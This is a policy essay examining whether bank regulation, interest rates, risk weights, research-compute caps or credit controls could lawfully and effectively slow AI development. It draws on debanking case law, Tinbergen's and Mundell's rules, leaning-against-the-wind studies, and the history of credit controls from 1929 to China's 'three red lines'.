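Regulators violate the Constitution when they pressure businesses in order to punish a customer's speech. The Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. Vullo then sent guidance letters urging banks and insurers to consider the reputation risk of dealing with the NRA.

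The justices did not decide whether the allegations were true, but all nine agreed that, if they were, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten a company with regulatory action to make it punish someone else's speech. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Officials who do the same thing now will find it harder to argue that the law was unclear.

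*Vullo* would protect an AI company if a regulator urged banks to drop it for lobbying against a safety bill. It would help much less if the regulator objected to the company training dangerous models. The company could argue that code and the text its models produce are speech, but the Court did not address that question in *Vullo*, which was about the NRA's advocacy.

### How the backlash became law

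On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans." It cited Operation Choke Point and directed regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance. It also directed them to look for banks that had turned away customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because the bank disfavored their lawful business for political reasons.

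The OCC and the FDIC made the change binding with a rule that took effect on June 9, 2026. It bars them from criticizing a bank because of reputation risk, or from encouraging it to drop a customer on that basis. They also may not act to discourage lawful business activities that officials disfavor "for political reasons". The ban covers spoken remarks by any employee, as well as denied applications and extra capital requirements. The agencies reported in the Federal Register (2026) that the OCC's reputation ratings did not help predict which banks would fail once its other ratings were taken into account, which suggests that supervisors gave up little of financial value.

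The Fed's version of the OCC and FDIC's prohibition on using reputation risk was still a proposal in April 2026, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC codify the prohibition on the use of reputation risk*. In June, the three agencies removed the term from 15 shared guidance documents, according to Newsroom America's list of OCC announcements.

In August the OCC and the FDIC went further and told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. The new standards also make it harder to formally criticize a bank and leave banks with more of the responsibility for smaller risks, according to Sanneh (2026) in *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*. Three months later the Fed and the Bank of England published their warnings about AI debt. An OCC examiner who wants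 to raise an early concern about data center loans now needs stronger evidence.

Operation Choke Point was only part of the cause. The Trump administration wanted lighter regulation anyway, and the crypto industry lobbied hard for change. But the earlier episodes gave critics documents to quote, and the agencies cited damage to their "public legitimacy" as a reason for the rule.

Quiet pressure appeals to officials who want to slow AI because courts can rarely review it at first. In 2025, for example, a federal appeals court refused to hear a challenge to non-binding FDIC guidance, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC Nonbinding Guidance Creates No Judicially Reviewable Action*. An AI developer would also have to prove that its bank had acted because of the regulator. The payday lenders needed almost five years to get a settlement. But the secrecy makes officials look guilty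 when their letters become public, even if they had a good financial reason for sending them. Officials who restrain lending openly, under a law that authorizes it, avoid this problem.

### Whether the new protections cover AI developers

The 2026 rule clearly forbids an OCC examiner from telling a bank that the public is afraid of AI and that lending to a frontier developer will make the bank look bad. The rule's application is less certain if the examiner says instead that the developer's models might cause a catastrophe, though in practice it would probably still protect the developer. The examiner could argue that a fear of catastrophe isn't a political reason. But the agencies wrote that financial regulators should not "attempt to suppress lawful businesses", and the examiner would still need to show some connection to the bank's own losses.

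The protection does not bind state regulators or stop a bank from refusing an AI developer on its own initiative. A later administration could repeal it, although that would require a new rule and public comment.

Some states restrict banks' own choices through fair-access laws. In 2023, Florida barred banks from refusing customers for reasons that are not "quantitative, impartial, and risk-based", including a customer's line of business. Tennessee passed a similar law for the largest banks in 2024. A bank in Florida could still reject a data center loan because it expected the borrower to default, but it might break the law if it did so because its managers feared AI. Banks with federal charters may argue that federal law overrides these state laws. Most of the leading American developers are in California, which has no such law.

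Federal supervisors are now pressing banks in the other direction. In October 2026 the OCC announced that the nine largest national banks had all, at some time since 2020, maintained policies that disadvantaged customers because of their views or lawful businesses. A large bank that stopped lending to AI developers on safety grounds could expect questions from its regulator.

### What supervisors can still do about concentrated loans

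The 2026 rule still expressly allows supervisors to act when a bank has lent too much to one industry. The agencies gave the example of a bank that has a large concentration of loans in one sector and manages the risk poorly. Supervisors could lawfully criticize the bank, even though this might discourage it from lending more to that sector, because discouraging the sector would not be their purpose.

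Concentration is a danger with data centers because buildings with different owners may depend on the same tenant. For example, a bank with $10 billion of capital might lend $800 million to each of ten data center owners. No single loan looks alarming, but all ten owners might rent to one AI developer. If that developer failed and the bank lost 40% of what it had lent them, it would lose $3.2 billion, almost a third of its capital. An examiner who didn't raise this risk for fear of a debanking complaint would be neglecting the job.

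A developer might still suspect that the examiner's real aim was to slow AI. The agencies said they would look for evidence of intent in weak justifications, unequal treatment of similar cases, and actions that cut a business off from finance completely. An examiner can avoid all three by putting the loss estimate in writing, applying the same limit to a bank with equally concentrated hotel loans, and leaving the first bank free to make data center loans that depend on other tenants.

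## Whether financial tools suit the goal of AI safety

Even if a regulator has clear legal authority over AI lending, using that authority might do little to make AI safer. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists worked out how many policy tools a government needs to reach several goals at once, and how it should match the tools to the goals.

### Two goals and one interest rate

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen showed in 1952 that a government generally needs at least as many independent tools as it has goals, a result now called Tinbergen's rule. Its simplest form is

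y = Az

where y lists the changes the government wants in its targets and z lists the changes it makes to its instruments. A is a matrix, a grid of numbers that each give the effect of one instrument on one target. If there are as many instruments as targets, and no instrument merely duplicates the effects of others, there is exactly one solution for any y. With fewer instruments than targets, a solution exists only if the government happens to want changes in the proportions its instruments produce.

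Suppose that each point on the policy rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points and the annual growth of AI investment by 2 points, and that larger changes have proportionally larger effects. These numbers are invented. If the central bank raises its rate by r points, then

change in inflation = −0.5r

change in AI investment growth = −2r

If inflation is 3% and the target is 2%, the bank needs to raise the rate by 2 points, which also cuts AI investment growth by 4 points. To cut that growth by 10 points, it would have to raise the rate by 5 points. Inflation would then fall by 2.5 points to 0.5%, well below the target, so no single interest rate achieves both goals.

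Lastra points out that the narrow model of central banking, with price stability as its one main goal, follows Tinbergen's rule. A central bank given a second goal without a second tool would have to miss at least one of the goals most of the time.

### Adding a risk weight

Bank supervisors could also raise the risk weight on AI data center loans from 100% to 250%. With a 10% capital ratio, a bank would then need $25 million of capital for a $100 million loan instead of $10 million. If shareholders' money costs the bank 8 percentage points more than debt, the additional $15 million of capital would add $1.2 million a year to the bank's costs, or 1.2 percentage points on the loan. The same change added 0.84 points in the earlier example because the capital ratio and the cost gap were smaller. The 1.2-point estimate assumes that the bank passes on the whole cost and that its shareholders demand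 the same return even though more capital has made the bank safer. They would probably accept a little less, which would make the increase smaller than 1.2 points.

The effect on AI also depends on how much construction banks pay for. Suppose they finance a quarter of it, their borrowers can't switch to other lenders, and a point on loan costs discourages that quarter as much as a point on the policy rate would. The higher risk weight then cuts AI investment growth by 1.2 × 2 × ¼, or 0.6 points. If it doesn't affect inflation, and supervisors make w increases of this size, the second equation becomes

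change in AI investment growth = −2r − 0.6w

There is now a solution, r = 2 and w = 10, that lowers inflation by 1 point and AI investment growth by 10. But ten such increases would mean a risk weight of 1,600%, and the bank would need $160 million of capital to lend $100 million. Even if the bank funded the entire loan with shareholders' money, the loan would cost only 7.2 points more, and AI investment growth would fall by 7.6 points in total. In practice, borrowers would also switch to selling bonds. So the two tools satisfy Tinbergen's rule, but the risk weight is too weak to reach the target for AI investment.

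### Matching tools to goals

Tinbergen's rule leaves open which official should pursue which goal. Mundell (1962), in *The Appropriate Use of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, studied a country with a fixed exchange rate that wants full employment and wants to stop losing foreign currency. It can change its interest rate or its budget, and each affects both goals. Suppose the finance ministry raises taxes so that people buy fewer imports. Unemployment then threatens to rise, so the central bank cuts interest rates, and investors move their money abroad. The country then loses more foreign currency than before, and the next round of changes makes matters worse. If the central bank instead tries to stop the currency losses and the finance ministry pursues full employment, each round brings the country closer to both goals.

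Mundell concluded that governments should pair each policy with the objective it influences most relative to other policies. In the example above, the policy rate affects AI investment more than inflation, but governments should still use it to target inflation because the risk weight can't affect inflation.

Using the policy rate to slow AI could set off a similar conflict. As unemployment rose, Congress might cut taxes or subsidize construction to protect jobs, and some of the money would go to data centers. The Fed would then have to raise rates again to get the same slowdown.

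### How AI investment responds to interest rates

The assumption that a one-point increase in the policy rate cuts AI investment growth by 2 points may overstate the effect. Krugman explains in *Warning* that interest rates matter less for short-lived assets. At an interest rate of 5%, an asset that earns $1 a year for 50 years is worth about $18.30 today. At 8%, it is worth a third less. But an asset with the same yearly earnings that lasts only five years, like an AI chip, loses just 8% of its value. Krugman was arguing that the Fed could not rescue the AI industry by cutting rates, and he noted that repeated cuts did not save technology stocks after 2000. The same reasoning suggests that modest increases would not stop the boom.

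The AI boom took off while the Fed was raising interest rates and then keeping them high. According to the Levy Economics Institute's *If at First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try Again*, the Fed raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to between 5.25% and 5.5% by July 2023 and held it there for more than a year. Investment might have grown faster at lower rates, but a rise of more than 5 percentage points didn't prevent the boom. Hoffman (2026) observed in *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed* that the largest AI companies kept borrowing after the Fed started raising rates again in September 2026.

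A central bank that raised interest rates to slow AI would put builders and carmakers out of business long before it stopped a well-funded AI laboratory. Ajay Rajadhyaksha, Barclays' global chairman of research, said in 金融界's *美联储最怕的事发生了* (2026) that higher rates normally cool the economy through housing. If AI investment keeps driving growth despite higher rates, the Fed has to hurt rate-sensitive industries more to control inflation.

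The Levy Economics Institute warns that this could change, because more AI investment now depends on debt. Higher rates might do little for a while and then bankrupt several heavily indebted companies at once. In that case the fixed numbers in Tinbergen's matrix would be misleading, and a central bank that tried to slow AI investment by 10 points might have no effect or cause a crash.

### The dispute over raising rates against bubbles

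Central bankers have long argued about a similar use of interest rates, known as leaning against the wind, which means setting rates higher than inflation and employment justify to restrain a boom in credit or asset prices. Before 2008, the usual view was that central banks should ignore such booms and repair the damage after a crash. The financial crisis showed how expensive those repairs could be, and economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) have since argued for leaning against the wind.

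Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, thinks the costs of raising interest rates to prevent financial crises are much larger than the benefits. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (Svensson, 2016) considers a policy rate that is 1 percentage point higher for a year. Unemployment rises by about half a point within two years. People also borrow less, which helps because financial crises have tended to follow rapid borrowing. But after five years the higher rate has reduced debt by only about 0.25%, which lowers the annual chance of a crisis by roughly 0.02 percentage points. Svensson assumes that a crisis adds 5 points to unemployment. If one came anyway, unemployment would be 5.5 points above normal instead of 5, because the higher rate had already weakened the economy.

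*Cost-benefit Analysis of Leaning against the Wind*, a 2019 survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, sets out a simpler calculation based on work at the International Monetary Fund. The calculation squares the rise in unemployment, because large rises do disproportionate harm, and multiplies the result by the number of years the rise lasts.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: crisis 0.3 percentage points less likely | 0.003 × 5² × 6 years | 0.45 |
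| Cost: unemployment half a point higher | 0.5² × 4 years | 1.00 |

The cost of leaning is about twice the benefit, even with the largest estimate of how much higher rates reduce the chance of a crisis. With an average estimate, it is more than 30 times the benefit. Some studies in the survey favor leaning, but two of them put the best amount at only 0.03 and 0.06 percentage points.

The BIS economists Filardo and Rungcharoenkitkul (2016), in *A quantitative case for leaning against the wind*, object that this method tests a single rate increase, often late in a boom. In their model, financial excesses build on themselves, and a central bank that leans a little throughout the cycle does better than one that ignores the boom or steps in late. The policy rate also has an advantage over a risk weight because, they argue, borrowers can get around targeted rules, whereas the policy rate is "the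 universal price of leverage and risk".

Svensson replies that he also looked for the best policy over time and counted effects for up to ten years. He thinks the BIS economists get a different answer because they assume a crisis does the same damage however weak the economy was beforehand. The economists Tobias Adrian and Nellie Liang argued that his result depends on how strongly interest rates affect the chance of a crisis. Svensson (2017), in *Re-evaluating the result that the costs of ‘leaning against the wind’ exceed the benefits*, calculates that the effect of borrowing on that chance would have to be about six times the standard estimate for leaning against the wind to break even.

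Historical evidence supports Svensson on rate increases made during a boom. Schularick, Ter Steege and Ward, in *Leaning Against the Wind and Crisis Risk*, studied nearly all the financial cycles in advanced economies since the 19th century and found that such increases were more likely to trigger crises than prevent them. *Leaning Against the Wind: An Empirical Cost-Benefit Analysis* compared several policy tools and found that tightening macroprudential rules brought net benefits while tightening monetary policy brought net losses, as Mundell's principle would suggest. Neither result refutes the BIS argument for leaning throughout the cycle, but a central bank that started leaning against the AI boom now would be late even by the BIS economists' standards.

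These findings concern banking crises, and someone worried about an AI catastrophe would weigh the costs differently. In the units of the table, a financial crisis costs 150 (5² × 6) and the rate increase costs 1. A person who thought an AI catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a financial crisis should accept the higher unemployment if it made the catastrophe less likely by just 1 in 150,000. A bigger problem than unemployment is that nobody knows whether the rate increase would make a catastrophe less likely. Svensson could use records of financial crises in 14 countries since 1870, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes.

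### Gomes on rates and AI

In August 2026, a month before the Fed raised rates, Gomes argued that the Fed should match its tools to the problems it faces. Persistent inflation would justify higher rates, but hidden debts in the AI industry require better data and better models of how losses could spread. Raising rates without understanding those debts could bankrupt the borrowers and discourage useful investment.

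Gomes is particularly worried about productivity losses that nobody would notice. In the mid-1990s, unemployment was low enough that many at the Fed wanted to raise rates. Alan Greenspan, then chair, suspected that productivity was growing faster than the Fed's models assumed and largely resisted. Unemployment kept falling and inflation stayed low. Gomes argues that if the Fed had kept tightening, some of that decade's productivity boom might never have happened, and nobody could have measured the loss. He thinks the damage could be permanent with AI, because data centers built and expertise developed in another country may stay there.

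People who want AI to slow down would see a drop in investment as the point of the policy. But they should share Gomes's concern about investment moving abroad, since a dangerous model is no safer if it is trained in another country. Gomes's argument also conflicts with Krugman's. If AI investment hardly responds to interest rates, the Fed can raise rates without reducing that investment much, but it also can't use rates to slow AI.

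Both arguments support keeping the Fed out of AI policy, and so does Gomes's objection to central bankers choosing AI projects. Setting a separate risk weight for loans to data centers that train frontier models would come close to choosing projects, unless those loans really were riskier.

### Why the price of money is a poor guide to danger

Even a financial tool strong enough to slow AI investment would work by raising the cost of borrowing, while the danger from a model depends on what it can do and how well its developer secures it. Suppose two developers each borrow $5 billion to train equally capable models. One tests its model for dangerous abilities, blocks requests for help with weapons, and makes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) hard to steal. The other does none of this. An additional 1.2 percentage points of interest would cost each of them $60 million a year.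 The careful developer also pays for its precautions, and higher interest gives it a reason to cut them.

The link between money and danger also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a model costs $1 billion to train this year and the cost halves every year, a company with $250 million could train one like it two years from now. Regulators who delayed a large data center by two years would slow the leading developers but do little about the smaller companies catching up. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people who want to misuse the model need only enough money to run it.

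In Tinbergen's terms, AI safety is another policy target, and the effects of financial tools on it are mostly unknown. Some tools could even make AI less safe. Adding financial tools won't help unless at least one of them reliably affects safety.

### Limits on research computing

Governments could instead limit the computing power that developers use for research, as some proposals for slowing AI would. A developer divides its chips between serving customers and doing research, which includes running experiments and training new models. A government could cap the total computing power used for research, tax research use below the cap, and limit the size of any single training run in case a developer hid part of its research.

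Suppose a company has one million chips and uses half of them for research. If the government caps research at 200,000 chips, the company can move the other 300,000 to serving customers. Its revenue might rise, and its lenders would have little reason to worry. If loans became more expensive instead, the company might buy 900,000 chips rather than a million, but it could still use 500,000 of them for research.

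| Tool | What it changes directly | Main weakness for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rate | The cost of nearly all borrowing | Hurts other industries first |
| Risk weight on AI loans | The cost of bank loans to AI projects | Companies can sell bonds instead |
| Cap on research computing | How fast developers can experiment and train models | Better software gets more from the same chips |
| Security and testing rules | How developers protect and release models | Depends on tests that detect dangerous abilities |

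A cap on research computing also has problems. Inspectors would need access to company records and would have to distinguish research from customer service, which is difficult when a company uses its own models to write code. The government would have to lower the cap as software improved. Developers in other countries could catch up unless their governments adopted similar limits. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, and a cap would also slow medical research. But a cap acts directly on the development of new models, with much less effect on inflation, mortgages or bank lending. By Mundell's principle, a government that wanted to slow AI for safety reasons should start with the cap and use interest rates to control inflation.

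### When the better tool is politically unavailable

Supporters of financial action can reply that this comparison is unrealistic, because a research cap would almost certainly need a new law in the United States and Congress may not pass one. If it doesn't, a risk weight that slows AI slightly might be better than nothing, just as some people supported green monetary policy because carbon taxes had stalled.

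The reply is reasonable about tools in general, since governments often use imperfect ones. A gasoline tax is a crude way to reduce traffic jams, but it does make people drive less. The financial tool would also need to work at least partly, and it is uncertain whether more expensive loans would make AI safer at all.

The answer to the legitimacy objection depends on why the better tool is unavailable. If Congress has considered a research cap and rejected it, a supervisor who slows AI through bank capital rules is overriding that decision. If Congress hasn't acted, the case is less clear, because lobbying or the Senate's rules can block limits that most voters want. But a supervisor can't reliably tell whether that has happened or voters really disagree, and officials on either side of the AI debate could claim that most voters secretly agreed with them. Congress's failure to act also doesn't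 give the supervisor any new legal power.

Financial tools are far too slow for an emergency, which is when the case for acting without waiting for Congress would be strongest. Suppose a developer were weeks away from training a model that experts believed could escape human control. Many people would forgive an official who stretched a financial power to prevent a disaster. But interest rates take more than a year to have their full effect, a new capital rule normally requires months of public comment, and neither would take away chips the developer already owned. The official would need a power to stop the training run directly.

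## Credit controls and directed credit as precedents

Until the 1980s, many central banks had stronger tools than interest rates and risk weights. Credit controls are official limits on the amount, terms or purpose of lending, and directed credit is the use of official influence to steer loans toward chosen sectors. Most industrialized countries outside North America directly limited bank lending for much of the period from 1945 to the 1980s, according to *Credit policy and the ‘debt shift’ in advanced economies* (Bezemer, Ryan-Collins and colleagues, 2021). These countries usually favored exports, farming and manufacturing over imports, services and household borrowing. The United States used credit controls less often, and mostly in wartime.

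### American controls before 1980

In February 1929 the Federal Reserve Board tried to stop banks from financing stock market speculation without making other loans more expensive. The Federal Reserve Act barred the Fed from lending against loans made for trading in stocks. The Board therefore told banks that they had no reasonable claim to Fed credit while they were making speculative loans. The New York Fed doubted that this would work and wanted a higher interest rate instead. Companies with spare cash and other non-bank lenders replaced the banks, and by the autumn they supplied most of the money that stockbrokers borrowed. The Board let New York raise its rate in August, two months before the crash. In 1934 Congress gave the Fed explicit power, which it still has, to set margin requirements that limit how much an investor can borrow to buy shares.

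President Roosevelt ordered controls on consumer credit in August 1941, under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The Fed had promised to keep interest rates low, so it could not raise them to fight wartime inflation. Its Regulation W instead set minimum down payments and maximum repayment periods for goods bought on credit. Consumer credit halved within two years, but Schreft points out in *Credit Controls* that many of the goods were also unavailable.

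Congress withdrew the authority in 1947, restored it for less than a year in 1948, and granted it again for the Korean War. Regulation X then added limits on credit for real estate construction. In January 1951, 400 economists signed a letter supporting selective controls. But a congressional subcommittee later found that the controls had allocated credit inefficiently, and Congress repealed the authority in 1953.

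The next program was nominally voluntary. In 1965 President Johnson wanted to reduce the flow of dollars abroad, and the Fed asked banks to keep their foreign lending within 105% of its level at the end of 1964. Congress passed a law that year to protect banks from antitrust suits if they cooperated with one another. The banks largely complied at home, but they expanded their London branches, which could lend dollars raised outside the United States. The government ended the program in 1974, after fixed exchange rates collapsed.

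By then Congress had created a much broader power. In December 1969 two House Democrats, Leonor Sullivan and Henry Reuss, attached the Credit Control Act to a bill extending limits on the interest that banks could pay savers. Congress held no hearings on the amendment. President Nixon called it "unnecessary and undesirable" but signed the bill because he wanted the interest limits.

The act, part of *Public Law 91-151* (1969), let the president authorize the Fed to control "any or all extensions of credit" after finding that this was necessary or appropriate to prevent or control inflation caused by excessive credit. The Fed could then set maximum loan sizes and interest rates, or prohibit a kind of lending. The act covered every kind of lender, not just banks. Opponents in the House warned that it could create a "credit police state".

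### The March 1980 program

In 1978 President Carter called credit controls "inefficient, inequitable and costly to administer". By early 1980 consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of 18%, and Carter faced a challenge from Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted mandatory wage and price controls. Schreft concludes from White House memos that Carter's advisers supported consumer credit controls for political reasons. Paul Volcker, then chair of the Fed, told the Senate in February that he opposed using the Credit Control Act, but the Fed cooperated.

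The Treasury asked Attorney General Benjamin Civiletti whether the plan was legal. In *The President's Authority to Regulate Extensions of Credit* (1980), Civiletti advised that it was, because each measure fell within the act's plain wording and served its purpose of fighting inflation. Carter signed the order on March 14, and the Fed announced six measures.

| Measure | Main legal basis |
|---|---|
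| A request that banks and finance companies limit loan growth to 6–9% for the year | Credit Control Act |
| A deposit at the Fed equal to 15% of any increase in certain consumer credit | Credit Control Act |
| A deposit equal to 15% of any growth in money market funds | Credit Control Act |
| A 10% deposit on certain new borrowing by banks outside the Federal Reserve System | Credit Control Act |
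| An increase from 8% to 10% in a similar requirement for large member banks | Federal Reserve Act |
| A 3-point surcharge on large banks that borrowed often from the Fed | Federal Reserve Act |

The deposits earned no interest. A bank that lent customers an additional $100 on their credit cards had to leave $15 at the Fed, which cost it $2.40 a year if it paid 16% for its money. The rule exempted mortgages and car loans and covered less than half of consumer credit. The Fed also discouraged loans for takeovers and speculation and asked banks to look after small businesses, farmers and homebuyers, but it let each bank decide whom to refuse.

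The Fed expected a modest effect. Kling's *forgotten macroeconomic history* quotes an interview in which Volcker later said that the Fed had designed the credit card rule so that nobody would have to pay for some time, and that the economy then "fell like a rock". People cut up their credit cards and mailed the pieces to the president. Car sales also fell, although the rule exempted car loans. Consumer installment credit shrank at an annual rate of 8% in April and 13% in May. Consumer spending fell at a record annual rate of 9.8% in the second quarter, and early figures showed output falling at a rate of 8.5%. Unemployment rose by 1.6 percentage points in two months.

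On May 22, the day the first deposits on consumer credit were due, the Fed halved the requirement. It announced the end of the program on July 3, less than four months after it began. Spending recovered quickly. The interest rate that banks charged their best customers fell from 20% in April to 11% in July, then rose to 21.5% in December. Data Resources, a forecasting firm, estimated that the controls had reduced output but not inflation.

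A recession had already begun in January, so the controls did not cause all the damage. But consumer spending accounted for 79% of the shortfall in output, compared with an average of 35% in postwar recessions, which supports Schreft's view that the controls made the recession worse.

In December 1980 Carter reluctantly signed a law that set the Credit Control Act to expire on June 30, 1982. Some members of Congress tried to revive the Act and extend it to fighting unemployment and recession, but their bills died in committee.

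The 1980 program suggests that a higher risk weight could reduce lending by more than the earlier estimates imply. It would raise the cost of a loan by less than a percentage point, but the announcement might frighten lenders who expected tougher measures to follow. Professional investors would probably read the rules more carefully than consumers did in 1980, when many people did not understand what the program covered. If lenders did panic, though, the regulator could predict no better than the Fed did how far lending would fall or how quickly it would recover.

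### Controls in Britain, France, Japan and China

In Britain, the Bank of England Act 1946 let the Bank make recommendations to banks and, if the Treasury authorized it, give them orders. The Bank relied on requests. In 1965 it asked the main banks to limit growth in lending to private borrowers to 5% over the next year, and it told them to give priority to exports. It dropped these ceilings in 1971 to encourage competition between banks. From 1973 it imposed a penalty, the "corset", on banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Companies got around it by selling short-term debts that banks had guaranteed but did not hold. Once the government abolished controls on moving money abroad in 1979, banks could also arrange loans overseas, and the authorities ended the corset in 1980.

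The French state had more direct control. A law of December 1945 nationalized the Bank of France and the largest deposit banks and created a National Credit Council to oversee lending. The central bank limited how much each bank could borrow from it, and at times how fast each bank's lending could grow, with easier terms for favored purposes. Bezemer and colleagues draw on research by Eric Monnet, the historian who proposed a credit council with van 't Klooster, to explain why the system was hard to avoid. French companies depended on banks because the markets for shares and bonds were weak, and public or semi-public institutions made most of the longer-term loans. France dismantled the controls in the 1980s as it opened its financial markets.

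Under a practice called window guidance, the Bank of Japan told each large bank how much its lending could grow in the next quarter. No statute set out this power, but banks obeyed because they depended on the central bank's cheap loans. Bezemer and colleagues cite evidence that directed credit contributed to industrial growth in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, although these countries also had many other industrial policies. The Bank of Japan ended window guidance in 1991, after banks had financed an enormous property bubble.

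Japan also provides a clear case of evasion. In 1990 the Finance Ministry told banks not to increase lending to property companies faster than their total lending. The limit did not cover the *jusen*, specialist mortgage companies that also lent to developers, and farm cooperatives greatly increased their lending to the *jusen*. When the *jusen* failed a few years later, taxpayers covered part of the losses.

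China's limits on property developers are the most recent of these examples. In August 2020 the central bank and the housing ministry gave large developers three tests, known as the "three red lines":

- Liabilities, excluding money from homes sold in advance, could not exceed 70% of assets.
- Debt minus cash could not exceed shareholders' equity.
- Cash had to at least cover short-term debt.

A property developer that failed all three of China's debt tests could not increase its debt, while one that passed them all could increase it by up to 15% a year. China's central bank works under the country's cabinet, so it was carrying out government policy. The limits sharply reduced borrowing, though developers hid debts in joint ventures and delayed paying suppliers. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, defaulted in 2021 and many others followed, leaving buyers waiting for unfinished apartments.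 In late 2022 the authorities told banks to support the industry again.

China's experience is a warning about limiting credit to AI companies that need new loans to repay old ones. A sudden limit on neoclouds' total debt could bankrupt them.

### What the research finds about effectiveness and evasion

Bezemer and colleagues tested whether credit policy changed what banks financed in 17 advanced economies from 1973 to 2005. Over that period, the share of bank credit going to businesses outside finance fell from about 60% to 40%, while mortgages grew. They scored each country's credit controls from 0 (strictest) to 3 (fully liberalized). A one-point move toward liberalization was associated with a fall of about 2.5 percentage points in the business share. Selling state-owned banks was associated with a larger fall, but relaxing interest rate controls was associated with a rise, which the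 researchers had not expected.

This is some evidence that controls can redirect bank lending. But governments that wanted more people to own homes may have both relaxed the controls and encouraged mortgages, and the study could not separate the two effects. It also left out bonds and loans from non-banks. If a company that lost its bank loan sold bonds instead, the policy would look successful in the data even though the company had as much money as before. Ryan-Collins, one of the researchers, has written that the evidence "raises as many questions as it answers", but still wants policymakers to experiment with credit guidance for goals such as supporting a low-carbon economy.

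Controls on the total amount of lending have a better record. *Monetary Versus Macroprudential Policies* (Aikman, Bush and Taylor, 2016) examined British policy in this period and, according to Bezemer and colleagues, found that credit controls held down credit relative to national output more effectively than interest rates did. Higher interest rates raised that ratio, because they reduced output more than lending.

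Other researchers have studied the removal of controls. Grimm, Schularick and Verner (2026), in *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes*, recorded 386 changes in banking rules in 18 advanced economies since the Second World War. Removing one restriction on the supply of credit raised real private credit by about 3.5% over five years. Output rose for a few years and then returned to its earlier trend. After eight years, the cumulative risk of a financial crisis was 10 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. Baron and Green, in *The Aftermath of Credit Booms*, found a similar sequence of boom, recession and banking crisis after countries lifted ceilings on bank credit. If removing controls increased lending, the controls must have been restraining it, despite the evasion. The results also give regulators a financial-stability reason to restrain a credit boom, but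 they provide little evidence on whether limiting one industry's borrowing would slow that industry.

Evasion was easiest where borrowers had alternatives to banks. Bezemer and colleagues note that controls were easier to avoid in Britain and the United States, with their larger stock markets and non-bank lenders, than in France. Banks found loopholes too. When the Fed made American banks hold reserves against some kinds of new borrowing in October 1979, the banks could avoid the cost by having a foreign affiliate make the loan or by taking deposits for longer than a year. Schreft also describes companies rushing to borrow before controls were imposed. In early 1980 the treasurer of one steel company said he could "smell" controls coming and hurried to arrange $50 million of credit.

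### Who authorized the controls

Central banks steered credit for decades, in democracies as well as dictatorships, and they often distinguished between industries. The view that a central bank must never favor one kind of borrower is fairly recent.

But the same history offers little precedent for a central bank acting alone. Roosevelt and Carter authorized the main American programs under statutes, and France's controls rested on a law passed by an elected assembly. *Guiding Credit for the Climate Transition* (Ryan-Collins, 2024) describes postwar central banks as working closely with other government agencies to steer credit. Many of these central banks also took instructions from finance ministries.

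West Germany is a partial exception. Its central bank was relatively independent, yet it sometimes favored export industries when it refinanced banks' loans. It also guarded its independence. In 1972, Willy Brandt's government tried and failed to share control over two new instruments, which Van 't Klooster and Monnet cite as an example of central banks frustrating mandates they dislike. The German case shows that an independent central bank can direct some credit, but promoting exports was a widely shared national goal, and slowing AI is not.

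The Credit Control Act of 1969 was very broad, but even it would not have let President Carter restrict credit to an industry because its products were dangerous. Its only stated purpose was to control inflation. Representative Henry Reuss, who had helped write it, doubted that it covered even money market funds, since moving savings into them did not create excessive credit.

### What a credit-control law for AI would need

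Congress could reuse many of the 1969 act's mechanisms, but it would have to state a different purpose, such as reducing the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems, and specify who decides whether the danger justifies action. The Fed could collect the reports and enforce the limits, but an agency with technical expertise would have to assess the models.

In a law controlling credit for AI, the definition of a borrower would matter more than the definition of a bank. If the law covered only companies that train models, a separate company could borrow to build a data center and rent it to them. In 1980 the Fed made parent companies combine their subsidiaries' consumer credit in a single report. An AI law would also have to count projects that a developer supports through leases or guarantees, even if the developer owns no part of them.

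A rule that applied only to banks would not cover private credit. Suppose a developer plans to borrow $3 billion from banks, $4 billion in the bond market and $3 billion from private credit funds. If the government halved the bank loans and the funds replaced four-fifths of the missing $1.5 billion, the developer's borrowing would fall by only $300 million, or 3%. A limit of $8 billion on its total debt would reduce its borrowing by $2 billion, whoever the lenders were.

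Congress has already passed a law broad enough to cover private credit funds. The Credit Control Act of 1969 defined credit to include leases used as financing, securities underwriting and private sales of debt to investors. A limit on borrowing for AI might also be easier to enforce than the 1980 consumer credit rule, which covered more than 10,000 lenders, because far fewer companies borrow to build frontier AI. The law could make those companies responsible for staying within the limit. The Fed has placed duties on borrowers before, when it required 365 large nonfinancial companies to report certain borrowing each month.

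Three other sources of funding would be harder to control. A developer could sell new shares, which are not debt, or rent computing capacity from a hyperscaler that builds with its own cash. A foreign subsidiary could also borrow and build abroad, which a limit on domestic lending would not prevent. The law could cover share sales too, but it would then restrict investment in general.

Because Congress debates in public, developers would borrow as much as they could before the law passed. The law would therefore have to measure their debt from an earlier date and deal with loans that banks had already promised. In February 1980 large American banks had $248 billion of unused loan commitments, and the Fed could only suggest that the banks encourage customers with binding agreements to wait or borrow elsewhere.

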